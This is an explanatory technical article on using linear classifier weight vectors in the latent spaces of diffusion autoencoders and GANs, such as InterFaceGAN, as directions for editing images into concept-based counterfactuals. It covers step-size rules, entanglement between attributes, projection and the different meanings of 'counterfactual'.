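# Linear classifiers on latent codes as editing directions for concept-based counterfactuals

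## From a linear classifier to an edited image

A counterfactual image shows how something might have looked with one property changed, such as the same face with a smile or the same chest X-ray with a larger heart. One way to make such images combines a generative model with a linear classifier. The generative model turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and turns latent codes back into images. The classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish the codes of smiling faces from those of unsmiling ones, so its coefficients point roughly from "not smiling" towards "smiling". Adding a multiple of those coefficients to a face's code, and turning the result back into an image, makes the face smile more, or less if the multiple is negative.

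Researchers use the method to edit photographs, to show how a disease would look at a more severe stage, and to find out what an image classifier relies on. All three uses rely on the same one-line calculation. Working out what the resulting image is evidence of is much harder, and the answer depends partly on details of the calculation that are easy to miss.

### Images as codes

An encoder is a neural network that takes an image and returns a vector of fixed length, the image's latent code, z. A decoder turns a code back into an image. Researchers usually train the two together, without labels, by having the decoder rebuild each image from its code. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) built such a pair with a z of 512 entries, compared with 49,152 values in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Their decoder is a diffusion model, a network that starts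 from noise and gradually removes it to produce an image, using z at every step.

A latent space is semantic if position in it reflects meaningful content, so that nearby codes decode to similar things and a straight path between two faces passes through plausible faces. Not every space that images can be decoded from has this property. For example, an ordinary diffusion model can encode a photograph by running its denoising process backwards until only a noise pattern remains, and can recover the photograph quite accurately from that pattern. But when Preechakul and colleagues blended the noise patterns of two portraits, the decoded images kept the general composition and background colours and resembled neither person. When they blended two of their 512-number codes along with the noise patterns, one face changed gradually into the other.

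A code this short cannot hold everything, so a diffusion autoencoder keeps the remaining detail in a second code, the noise pattern from which the decoder starts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Bridge Autoencoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, treat this split as a defect because a decoder given the right z but a random noise pattern gets the details of the original face wrong. The split is also useful for editing, since changing z while keeping the noise pattern helps to leave the hair and the background where they were.

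The encoder and decoder can be trained separately. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) freeze an existing image model and train only a decoder for its codes, so an edit acts on the representation the model already computes.

### Training the probe

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and label. To train a probe for the concept "smiling", one encodes a set of labelled images and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the code. The word "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* by Alain and Bengio (2016), who fitted such classifiers to the successive layers of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

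For each code the probe computes a single number, the logit:

w·z + b

The weight vector w has one coefficient for each entry of z. The product w·z is the sum of each coefficient times its matching entry, and b is a constant. The probe predicts "present" if the logit is positive and "absent" if it is negative. The codes with a logit of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when codes have two entries, a plane when they have three, and a flat 511-dimensional surface when they have 512.

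There are several ways to choose w and b. Logistic regression turns the logit into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so that a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A linear support vector machine instead minimises a loss computed directly from the logits. An example adds nothing to the loss if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with a logit of at least 1 in absolute value; otherwise it adds an amount proportional to the shortfall. The loss also includes a penalty on the length of w. The surfaces with logits 1 and −1 lie at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so penalising a longer w favours a wider band between the classes.

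Different methods of fitting the classifier generally give different vectors. Every example affects a logistic regression, whereas a support vector machine's boundary depends only on examples that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. Preechakul and colleagues used logistic regression. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) list the support vector machine as the most common choice for concept vectors, with lasso, logistic and ridge regression as alternatives. They also show that weights chosen to separate two classes well can point away from the direction in which the concept varies.

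However w is obtained, it is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. Any two codes z₁ and z₂ on the boundary have a logit of zero, so w·z₁ + b = w·z₂ + b, and therefore w·(z₁ − z₂) = 0. This means w is perpendicular to the line through z₁ and z₂. Since the two codes were arbitrary, the same is true of every line within the boundary. Changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it.

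### How far to move

The edit adds a multiple of the weight vector to the code:

z' = z + s·w

Here w serves as the editing direction and s is the step size. To see what s does to the probe's score, put z' into the formula for the logit. The new logit is w·z + b + s(w·w), which is the old logit plus s times the squared length of w. Setting this equal to a target t and solving for s gives a rule for reaching any score:

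s = (t − w·z − b)/(w·w)

Suppose codes have two entries and training has produced w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5. An image with code z = (0, 0) has a logit of −5, which for a logistic probe means a probability of under 1% that the concept is present. The edit to this code depends on which of three targets we choose.

| Target | t | Step size s | New code z' | Length of the move |
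|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the boundary | 0 | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Reach a chosen logit of 2 | 2 | 0.28 | (0.84, 1.12) | 1.4 |
| Reflect across the boundary | 5 | 0.4 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |

Published methods that look different often apply this rule with different values of the target logit t. Stopping at the boundary produces an image to which the probe assigns a probability of one half, and such an image need not show the concept clearly. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) instead reflect the code across the boundary by setting t to the negative of the starting logit, which leaves the code as far from the boundary as it began. To show a particular grade of disease, they convert the grade into a distance from the boundary and move the code to that distance. Preechakul and colleagues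 set t to the median logit of real images that have the concept, so that every edited face reaches the same degree of smiling, for example, regardless of where it started.

A constant s adds the same amount to every logit. With s = 0.28 in the example, a code at −5 goes to 2 and a code at −1 goes to 6. Reflection takes a code at −0.5 to 0.5, which may have no visible effect, and a code at −20 to 20, where there may be no real images. Bender and colleagues object to fixed rules in general, including reflection, because any one setting is too weak for some images and pushes others outside the range of the data. They instead record the smallest and largest values that real images take along an editing direction and move each code to the limit on the desired side. This keeps the edited coordinate within a realistic range but, as they point out, doesn't make the code as a whole realistic. In images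 of faces, long moves may also start to change features unrelated to the concept.

Step sizes from two papers are comparable only if both multiply the same kind of vector. Many authors first divide w by its length. In the example, w/|w| is (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, so the number in front of it is the distance moved, which is 1 to reach the boundary and 1.4 to reach a logit of 2. Putting 1.4 in front of w itself would move the code by 7 and take the logit to 30. Atad and colleagues print a reflection formula that subtracts twice the distance to the boundary from the code but omits the unit vector that the distance has to multiply. Someone who used w in its place would move the code |w| times as far as intended. (In their notation, w is the latent code and n is the direction.) The length of w also depends on training. A stronger penalty shortens w, so multiplying it by the same s produces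 a smaller move.

### The shortest move and the decoded picture

The shortest move that changes the logit by a given amount is along w. If a move d raises the logit by c, then w·d = c. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so |d| is at least c/|w|, with equality only if d points along w. In the example, reaching the boundary takes a move of length 1 along w, compared with 1.25 if only the second entry of the code changes and about 1.67 if only the first does.

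Some methods deliberately take the longer route. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the system by Bender and colleagues, choose a direction v meant to carry a single concept and move along it until the probe's score changes sign but keeps its magnitude. For a probe without a constant term, the required move is −2(w·z)/(w·v) times v. When v = w, this is an ordinary reflection. When v is nearly perpendicular to w, the denominator is close to zero and the move becomes very large. This is one reason the later version stopped using this kind of formula to set the step and kept it only to test whether an edit crosses the boundary.

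Which move is shortest also depends on the units of the code. If we multiply the second entry of every code in the example by ten, the probe must have the weights (3, 0.4) to give the same scores. Its shortest move then runs almost entirely along the first entry, even though the images and the concept have not changed. Preechakul and colleagues rescale their codes to zero mean and unit variance before training the probe, make the edit on the rescaled codes, and undo the scaling before decoding. This convention is sensible, but the direction of the edit depends on it.

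The derivation uses only w, b and z, not the decoder, so it guarantees nothing about the decoded image. A small change to the code may change the image a lot, or not visibly at all. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that edits that followed gradients directly in an autoencoder's latent space produced only adversarial changes, which alter a classifier's output without altering anything a person would notice. That latent space was a compressed version of the image rather than a short semantic code like that of Preechakul and colleagues, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it does show that a short move in a latent space can be the wrong objective.

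The edit may also change more than the intended concept. Using a classifier for blond hair, Bender and colleagues illustrate how moving perpendicular to the boundary can alter hair colour, make-up and apparent gender together, because these occurred together in the training data. This entanglement is consistent with the results above. Moving along w is the smallest move that raises the score for "blond" by a given amount, and if make-up helps to predict blondness, that move also adds make-up. When Bender and colleagues rank directions by their effect on a classifier, they therefore encode the finished image again and check that the intended component moved the intended way. Although the logit of z' is known in advance, the logit of the decoded image has to be measured.

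### Concept activation vectors

In research on explaining neural networks, the same weight vector is called a concept activation vector, or CAV, a term Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collect images of a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, run both sets through a trained classifier, and record the activations (the internal values) at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that linear classifier's boundary.

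Kim and colleagues used the CAV to measure how fast the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", rises when the activations move a very small distance along it. They reported the share of zebra images for which the score rises at all. This test needs only the slope at the starting point, whereas a counterfactual image needs a step large enough to change the image visibly. They did not edit images with the CAV, and their main method has no decoder. Others had looked for concepts as directions before them. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's probes and work by Engel and others that explored concept vectors inside generative models.

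Training a linear classifier produces a weight vector for any set of examples, so even randomly chosen images yield a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept only the concepts whose scores differed consistently from chance. The step rule used for editing has no such check, so it will move any code across the boundary of a probe for a meaningless concept and reach exactly the requested logit.

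### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. The definition is broad enough to cover three claims that the same edited image, such as a chest X-ray edited along the direction for "enlarged heart", might support.

The weakest claim is that the edited image shows this X-ray with a larger heart. This claim is only about appearance, and a person who knows what enlarged hearts look like can judge it by eye. Most work on editing faces needs only this kind of claim.

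A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a classifier to reach a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made these explanations prominent with the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For images, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, ask which minimal change would flip the model's prediction. Such an explanation can be true even if the classifier relies on absurd criteria. Wachter and colleagues stress that it describes what the decision depends on, which need not reflect reality, and that producing it doesn't require knowledge of real-world causes.

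Their definition requires that all other variables stay constant, and an entangled edit breaks that condition. If the heart grows and the lungs also turn cloudy, a changed decision cannot be attributed to the heart. Atad and colleagues explain the probe itself, so crossing its boundary changes the decision they want to explain, at least in the latent space. If the target classifier is a separate network, it has to be run on the decoded image to find out whether its decision changes too.

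The causal claim is that if this patient's heart had been enlarged, the X-ray would have looked like this. "Counterfactual" here has the meaning it has in causal inference, which Shmueli and colleagues trace through the philosopher David Lewis, the statistician Donald Rubin and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A correct edited image would have to show the effects of an enlarged heart and leave out anything that merely tends to accompany one. A probe's weights do not separate effects from correlates, since both help to predict the label.

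Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, illustrate the difficulty with a data set of faces in which the older people are mostly men and the younger ones mostly women. Age turns hair grey but has no effect on gender. An edit that follows the correlations may turn a woman into a man while making her older, and it may fail to give her grey hair. Removing every side effect would also be wrong, because ageing should turn her hair grey. Pan and Bareinboim also prove that images and their labels alone cannot determine the correct causal counterfactual, and that in general, knowing the causal relations between the features is still not enough. Their method only approximates the counterfactual, while preserving the features the user chooses.

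## Face attributes in GAN latent spaces: InterFaceGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. The generator improves by learning to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator can make a new face from a code of 512 random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Unlike an autoencoder, a GAN has no encoder to compute codes for labelled photographs, and the faces it generates have no labels.

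*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) solved this by generating the faces first and having another network label them. The method is called InterFaceGAN. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested it in more detail on two generators: PGGAN, trained on the celebrity photographs of the CelebA-HQ data set, and StyleGAN, trained on the more varied FF-HQ.

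### From generated faces to a direction

The method has five steps:

1. Train an attribute predictor on labelled photographs. It scores smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and locates facial landmarks from which pose (left or right) follows.
2. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and score each one. The number is large partly because faces with glasses are rare.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
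4. Train a linear support vector machine on the codes of a random 70% of these, and hold back the other 6,000 for testing.
5. Divide the resulting weight vector by its length to get a direction n of length 1.

The edit adds s·n to a code, which moves it a distance of s. A positive s makes a face older, more masculine or more likely to wear glasses, depending on the attribute. The concept can be anything people can label. For example, Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated images by hand, trained a boundary on them, and repaired some of the defects by moving codes across it.

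Step 3 discards the middle 96% of faces because the predictor makes mistakes on ambiguous ones, such as middle-aged people when the attribute is age. Whether this changes the direction depends on how the attribute varies across the latent space. Suppose the score is a linear function of the code plus unrelated noise. Standard normal codes spread equally in all directions, so codes with high scores differ from the others, on average, only along the direction in which the score rises. Extreme and moderate examples therefore give the same direction, but extreme examples make it easier to estimate.

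Selecting samples with extreme scores neither removes nor adds to entanglement here. In PGGAN's faces, the age and male scores have a correlation of 0.42. If the scores are normally distributed, the top 2% by age are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in age and about 1.0 above the mean in the male score. A different cut-off would change both numbers but keep their ratio.

If the score is not linear, the choice of examples matters more. The features that separate the oldest-looking 2% from the youngest-looking 2% may not be those that make a 35-year-old look 45. The resulting error appears to be modest. *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (2021) computes a separate direction for each of many random faces and averages them, without using a support vector machine or selecting extreme examples, and reports edits of similar quality.

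*Talk-to-Edit* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of InterFaceGAN with several boundaries per attribute, one between each pair of neighbouring grades, such as a closed-mouth smile and one that shows some teeth. The edit switches direction as the face changes. As measured by a face-recognition network, this altered identity 3% to 13% less than a single direction did for bangs, glasses, smiles and age, but 9% more for beards. A single direction is therefore a usable average, but not the best direction at every point in the edit.

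### Does the boundary separate the faces?

For PGGAN, Shen and colleagues report the following percentages of correctly classified codes:

| Attribute | Held-out extremes | The other 480,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Smile | 96.9 | 78.5 |
| Age | 97.9 | 75.3 |
| Gender | 98.7 | 84.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 80.1 |

InterFaceGAN concludes that a flat boundary separates each attribute well, but the figures for the extremes are weak evidence of this. If the age score and a code's position along n were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the direction would account for only about half of the variation in the score. The boundary would still correctly classify about 99% of the extremes and 75% of all faces, which is close to the row for age.

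The remaining errors could come from the predictor's mistakes on ambiguous faces or from an attribute that does not vary linearly. Shen and colleagues give the first explanation for some poor results with StyleGAN, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. *Adaptive Nonlinear Latent Transformation for Conditional Face Editing* (Huang, 2023) notes that most methods of this kind assume that binary attributes separate well.

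### Re-scoring the edited faces

Shen and colleagues tested whether moving a code changes the image as intended. They edited the codes of 2,000 generated faces, decoded them and scored the faces again. The table gives the average change in each score for three of the edits. A positive change in the gender score means the face became more masculine.

| Edit | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
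|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, older | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| PGGAN, add eyeglasses | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| StyleGAN (W), older | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

All three edits raise the intended score. But in PGGAN, the edit meant to add glasses raises the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. Adding glasses also makes a face look considerably older (0.19), whereas making a face older barely affects its eyeglasses score (0.08).

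Re-scoring can miss the predictor's errors, because the same predictor was used to select the training faces. If it misclassifies heavy eyebrows as glasses, the direction will add heavy eyebrows and the test will count them as a success. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring side effects with a predictor they trained separately from the one used to build their system.

### The distance effect

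Moving a code a moderate distance across the boundary changes the attribute but leaves the person recognisable. Further out, the face no longer looks like the same person. Shen and colleagues call this the distance effect and put the threshold at 5 units from the boundary. To show the limit of an infinitely long move, they decoded the normal vector n itself, which contains nothing of the original face.

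They justify the threshold by the distribution of the codes, reporting that for codes with 512 entries, fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 units from a given boundary. This is easy to check for a boundary through the origin, and they found that the constant term in their boundaries was small. The distance of a code from such a boundary is n·z, a weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 because n has length 1. So n·z is itself standard normal, and the probability that it falls outside ±5 is about 6 in 10 million. The number of dimensions makes no difference. (The general inequality in their appendix is much looser, and for this case guarantees at best that about 96% of codes lie within 5 units.)

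Among 500,000 random faces, we would expect about 0.3 to lie beyond the threshold. The generator has had almost no training on such codes, so there is little reason to expect it to decode them well. Yet the code as a whole has hardly changed, so a check on its overall length would miss the problem. A typical code has a length of about √512, or 22.6, and moving it from the boundary to a distance of 5 turns it by only about 12 degrees.

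The end point therefore matters more than the distance moved, which is another reason not to move every face by the same amount. *Semi-supervised Image Attribute Editing using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) had already proposed a similar limit, advising users to stay within three standard deviations of the mean along an attribute's axis to preserve other facial features.

### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

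StyleGAN has two latent spaces. Like PGGAN, it first draws a code from a normal distribution, in a space called Z. Several network layers then convert this code into a second one, in a space called W (unrelated to the weight vector w), and the generator builds the image from the second code. Codes in W need not follow a normal distribution, so training can arrange them to suit the data.

One can train a boundary in either space, but Shen and colleagues found that boundaries in W classified the full set of faces much better than those in Z. Short edits looked similar in both spaces. In longer edits in Z, turning the head also changed skin colour, and ageing the face also changed its shape and the hair length. These stayed more stable in W.

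They also measured how far each edit changed a person's identity according to a face-recognition network, on a scale where 0 means no change:

| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

W does best on everything except pose, where Z does slightly better. Some change in identity is unavoidable, since glasses and a turned head make anyone harder to recognise. StyleGAN passes the W code to each of its 18 layers separately, so an edit can be confined to some of them. Applying the gender direction only to the third and fourth layers changed the gender score almost as much as applying it to all layers (0.44 versus 0.45) and changed identity slightly less (0.37 versus 0.40).

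The distance effect also occurs in W, although the 5-unit calculation does not apply there because W codes are not standard normal. *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows long gender edits in W that also change a person's apparent race from white to Asian. The researchers were promoting their own latent space and show only a few faces, so the examples do not establish how often this happens.

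Editing a real photograph requires first finding a latent code that reproduces it. Shen and colleagues either adjusted a code until its image matched the photograph, which took about three minutes, or used an encoder, which took less than a tenth of a second but preserved the person's identity less well. With PGGAN, the reconstructions were poor, and East Asian faces tended to come out looking Western.

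Many researchers use an extended space called W+, which reproduces photographs more closely because it allows a different code for each layer, but edits in it are worse. Li and colleagues found that long edits deteriorated most in W+. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) reports that InterFaceGAN's gender edits in W+ still add make-up and lipstick in one direction and a beard in the other.

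### Choosing the step size

Later users mostly set the step by hand. In *MaskFaceGAN*, Pernuš, Štruc and Dobrišek (2021) rebuilt InterFaceGAN on a newer version of StyleGAN and chose a step of 1 after some trials. A released program, *generate videos*, lists distances of 2 for a smile, 3 for pose or gender and 4 for age. These values depend on the scale of the codes, so a step of 4 in one latent space isn't necessarily a stronger edit than a step of 1 in another.

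Pernuš and colleagues noticed that the same step changed some photographs much more than others, most visibly when they made hair blond. The step always adds the same amount to the probe's logit, so the variation must come from the decoding. *Identity-preserving Editing of Multiple Facial Attributes by Learning Global Edit Directions* (2023) still describes InterFaceGAN as less sensitive to step size than two other methods, for which the researchers had to find the best step size for each face and attribute.

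The alternative is to choose the step size by its effect on the image. Before comparing latent spaces, Li and colleagues matched their edits both by eye and by a classifier's score. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) adjusts each method's edits until a classifier's logit for the intended attribute has risen by the same amount (1.5 standard deviations in one comparison), then examines what else has changed. Without such matching, a method can seem to have few side effects because its edits are weak. Even at matched strength, InterFaceGAN sometimes changed the person's identity.

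Jiang and colleagues take small steps, choosing a new direction at each one, and stop when a predictor's output reaches the desired grade. When they added glasses to 100 faces, the later directions differed more and more from the first, which suggests that a straight line is only a rough approximation to the best path. Their system preserved identity better than InterFaceGAN for all five attributes tested, but its training explicitly penalised changes of identity, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the curved path alone. *StyleFlow* (2020) likewise makes the direction depend on the starting code.

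### Correlated attributes become angles

In CelebA-HQ, older people are more often men, and older men are more likely to wear glasses. PGGAN reproduces these correlations in the faces it generates, and the angles between the editing directions reflect them. Shen and colleagues measured both the correlations in the generated faces and the angles. The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is their dot product, n₁·n₂, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for identical ones.

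| Pair | Correlation between scores | Cosine between directions | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.42 | 0.49 | 61° |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.35 | 0.38 | 68° |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.47 | 0.52 | 59° |

Pose and smile are nearly perpendicular to everything else, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.04.

The two middle columns agree because of InterFaceGAN's linear model, in which the score for attribute i is λᵢ(nᵢ·z), where λᵢ is the rate at which the score rises with distance from the boundary. Since the entries of z are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, two scores have covariance λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂) and standard deviations λ₁ and λ₂. Their correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which is n₁·n₂, the cosine.

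The same model explains the asymmetry between glasses and age. A move of length s along n₁ changes the second score by sλ₂(n₁·n₂). The cosine is the same in both directions, but λ differs between the attributes. In the re-scoring table, PGGAN's age edit raised the age score by 0.50 and its eyeglasses edit raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24. If both moves had the same length, multiplying these figures by the cosine of 0.38 predicts that adding glasses raises the age score by 0.19 and that ageing raises the eyeglasses score by 0.09. The measured values are 0.19 and 0.08. The asymmetry can therefore be explained by the eyeglasses score responding about half as strongly as the age score to a move of the same length along its own direction, without a one-way connection between the attributes.

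A generator also works less well on combinations of attributes that are rare in its training data. Jiang and colleagues found that adding glasses changed the person's identity more often for women than for men. They suggest that one reason is the small number of women with glasses in CelebA, the data set from which CelebA-HQ comes.

### Projecting out a second attribute

To make a face older without making it more masculine, Shen and colleagues remove from the age direction the part that points along the gender direction. Let n₁ be the direction for the attribute to change and n₂ the direction for the attribute to hold constant. We want a vector d = n₁ − c·n₂ that is perpendicular to n₂. This requires

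d·n₂ = n₁·n₂ − c(n₂·n₂) = 0

Because n₂ has length 1, c must equal n₁·n₂, and so

d = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Moving along d leaves the second probe's logit unchanged but makes the edit weaker. The squared length of d and the product d·n₁, which determines the effect on the first probe, both equal 1 − c². Dividing the product by the length of d shows that each unit of distance has √(1 − c²) times its former effect.

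If n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ = (0, 1), their dot product is 0.6, so d = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6·(0, 1) = (0.8, 0), which has length 0.8. A move of length 1 along n₁ takes a code 1 unit further from the first boundary and 0.6 units further from the second. A move of length 1 along d, in direction (1, 0), takes it 0.8 units further from the first boundary and leaves its distance from the second unchanged. Matching the original effect on the first attribute requires a move of length 1.25 along d. Adding d without rescaling it to unit length moves the code only 0.8 units and gives 0.64 of the original effect.

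For age and gender in PGGAN, whose directions have a cosine of 0.49, the loss is about 13% per unit of distance. Longer moves can offset this loss, but they bring the code closer to the region where the distance effect begins.

To hold several attributes constant, Shen and colleagues subtract the edit direction's projection onto the plane spanned by those attributes' directions. Subtracting the projection onto each direction separately would remove the shared part twice, because age and gender overlap. With the cosines above, separate subtraction would give an eyeglasses direction that makes faces look younger and more feminine. Subtracting the projection onto the plane avoids this and keeps about 84% of the effect per unit of distance.

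In InterFaceGAN's examples, projection aged a face without masculinising it and added glasses without changing apparent age or gender. However, projection guarantees only that the second probe's score stays constant, so the attribute in the image stays constant only to the extent that the probe tracks it. Pernuš and colleagues found that projection removed most of the unwanted ageing when they turned hair grey, but that projecting out pale skin had no visible effect on hair-colour edits, although the two attributes are strongly correlated. They also needed manual analysis to decide which attributes to project out.

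In their survey, people chose the best result from six editing methods. Projection raised InterFaceGAN's share of the choices from 7.5% to 10.0% on the first of three sets of photographs, but lowered it from 18.6% to 14.7% on the second and from 18.8% to 10.8% on the third. Both versions used a step of 1, so weaker edits may be part of the reason.

This limits what projected edits can show in tests of other systems. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) uses similar directions, also made perpendicular to each other, to generate grids of faces that vary in hair length and skin tone. Perpendicular directions don't ensure that other relevant features stay constant across the grid, so a difference in an algorithm's output may not be due to skin tone. A single boundary may also describe an attribute better for some groups than for others. *Fair Attribute Classification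 through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) fits a separate boundary for each group, such as men and women, when an attribute's boundary differs greatly between them.

### Perpendicular directions in W

Projection barely changes the editing directions in W because they are already nearly perpendicular. When n₁·n₂ is close to zero, d is almost the same as n₁. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) re-scored InterFaceGAN's edits and judged projection unnecessary in W because edits without it had few side effects.

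Ageing a face in W still tends to add glasses. In the re-scoring table, it raises the gender score by only 0.03 but the eyeglasses score by 0.20, more than twice the eyeglasses increase in PGGAN. This comparison is loose because the two generators were trained on different photographs. Shen and colleagues describe the direction as an "eyeglasses-included age direction" that is nearly perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. As the face ages, the eyeglasses probe's logit stays almost constant even though glasses appear in the picture.

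Unlike codes in Z, codes in W don't have to vary equally and independently in all directions, so two attributes can be correlated across faces even when their directions are perpendicular. This explains why the angles in W no longer match the correlations in the data, but the added glasses need another explanation. If the eyeglasses score rose only along the eyeglasses direction, moving perpendicular to it would leave the score unchanged. So either the support vector machine has missed the true direction or no single direction describes the attribute. Shen and colleagues suspect that linear boundaries are inaccurate in W and suggest trying a non-linear classifier.

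## Editing real photographs with diffusion autoencoders

Editing a photograph with InterFaceGAN requires first finding a code from which the generator reproduces it, and the reproduction is usually inexact. The diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues computes codes directly from the photograph and can decode them into an almost exact copy. If an edited face looks wrong, the editing direction is therefore more likely to be at fault than the encoding.

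### Two codes for one photograph

The encoder computes the 512-number latent code z, and running the decoder backwards gives the detail code, a noise pattern with as many values as the image.

Training uses only z. For each photograph x₀, the encoder computes z, and the training program mixes random noise into the photograph:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · noise

As t rises, α_t falls from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) to nearly 0 (hardly any photograph). The decoder predicts the noise from x_t, t and z, and its error trains both networks. When noise hides most of the face, the decoder can predict well only if z contains information about what is hidden. The encoder therefore learns to encode features like face shape and lighting in z, without any labels.

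To make an image, the decoder starts from pure noise. At each step it predicts the noise ε, calculates an estimate x̂₀ of the clean image, and mixes the two again at the next lower noise level:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

This formula adds no new randomness, so the process also works in reverse. Mixing at the next higher noise level, rather than the next lower one, turns a photograph into a noise pattern step by step. Decoding that pattern with the same z gives back almost the same photograph.

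The decoder receives z at every step, so the noise pattern mainly has to record what z leaves out. Preechakul and colleagues checked this by decoding one z with several random noise patterns. Small details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth varied, while the overall appearance stayed the same. Changing z produced a different person. An edit therefore changes z and keeps the photograph's own noise pattern.

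The detail code does not fit the edited z perfectly, because it was matched to the old z. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) edited facial expressions in the same latent space and occasionally saw small changes in the background.

### What a GAN loses

A GAN's code of 512 numbers cannot hold every detail of a photograph. The generator may also be unable to produce the photograph at all, because GANs often learn only part of the variety in their training data. Kirchner and colleagues avoided GANs partly because fitting a photograph into one can change facial details, including the small muscle movements they wanted to edit.

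Preechakul and colleagues compared how well models trained on FFHQ faces reconstructed 30,000 CelebA-HQ photographs. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical images score 1. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network computes from each image, and the last column gives the mean squared difference between pixels. Identical images score 0 on these two measures.

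| Model | Numbers in the code | SSIM | LPIPS | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, W | 512 | 0.677 | 0.168 | 0.016 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, random detail code | 512 | 0.677 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| StyleGAN2, W+ | 7,168 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, own detail code | 49,664 | 0.991 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |

With a random detail code, the diffusion autoencoder reconstructs images no better than StyleGAN2's W space by SSIM, although its images are much closer to the originals by LPIPS. Nearly all the exactness of its reconstructions comes from the detail code, which is as large as the image, so near-perfect reconstruction is poor evidence of how much information z contains. It is still useful for editing because the changes start from the photograph itself rather than a similar image.

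### One step size per photograph

Preechakul and colleagues fit logistic regression probes to the rescaled codes of the 30,000 faces in CelebA-HQ, one for each of the 40 labelled attributes. To edit a photograph, they move its z along a probe's weights and decode the result with the original detail code. Adding an attribute requires only a new probe, because the autoencoder stays unchanged.

The measurements used the median rule, which sets each photograph's step size so that its logit reaches the median logit of real images with the attribute.

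The result of a fixed step depends on the starting face. Kirchner and colleagues ran into this problem when they edited action units, the individual muscle movements that psychologists divide facial expressions into. Adding a fixed amount of one movement to a face that already shows some of it gives an unknown total. This was a serious problem because they wanted to use the edited faces as labelled training data.

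The method solves this by first making each face neutral, so that every edit starts from the same expression. A small neural network predicts all the action units from z, and an optimiser changes z in many small steps until the network predicts a neutral face. A penalty on the distance from the original code keeps the face recognisable. The method then adds a fixed multiple of w. Some complex expressions left traces after this neutralising step, such as a slightly open mouth.

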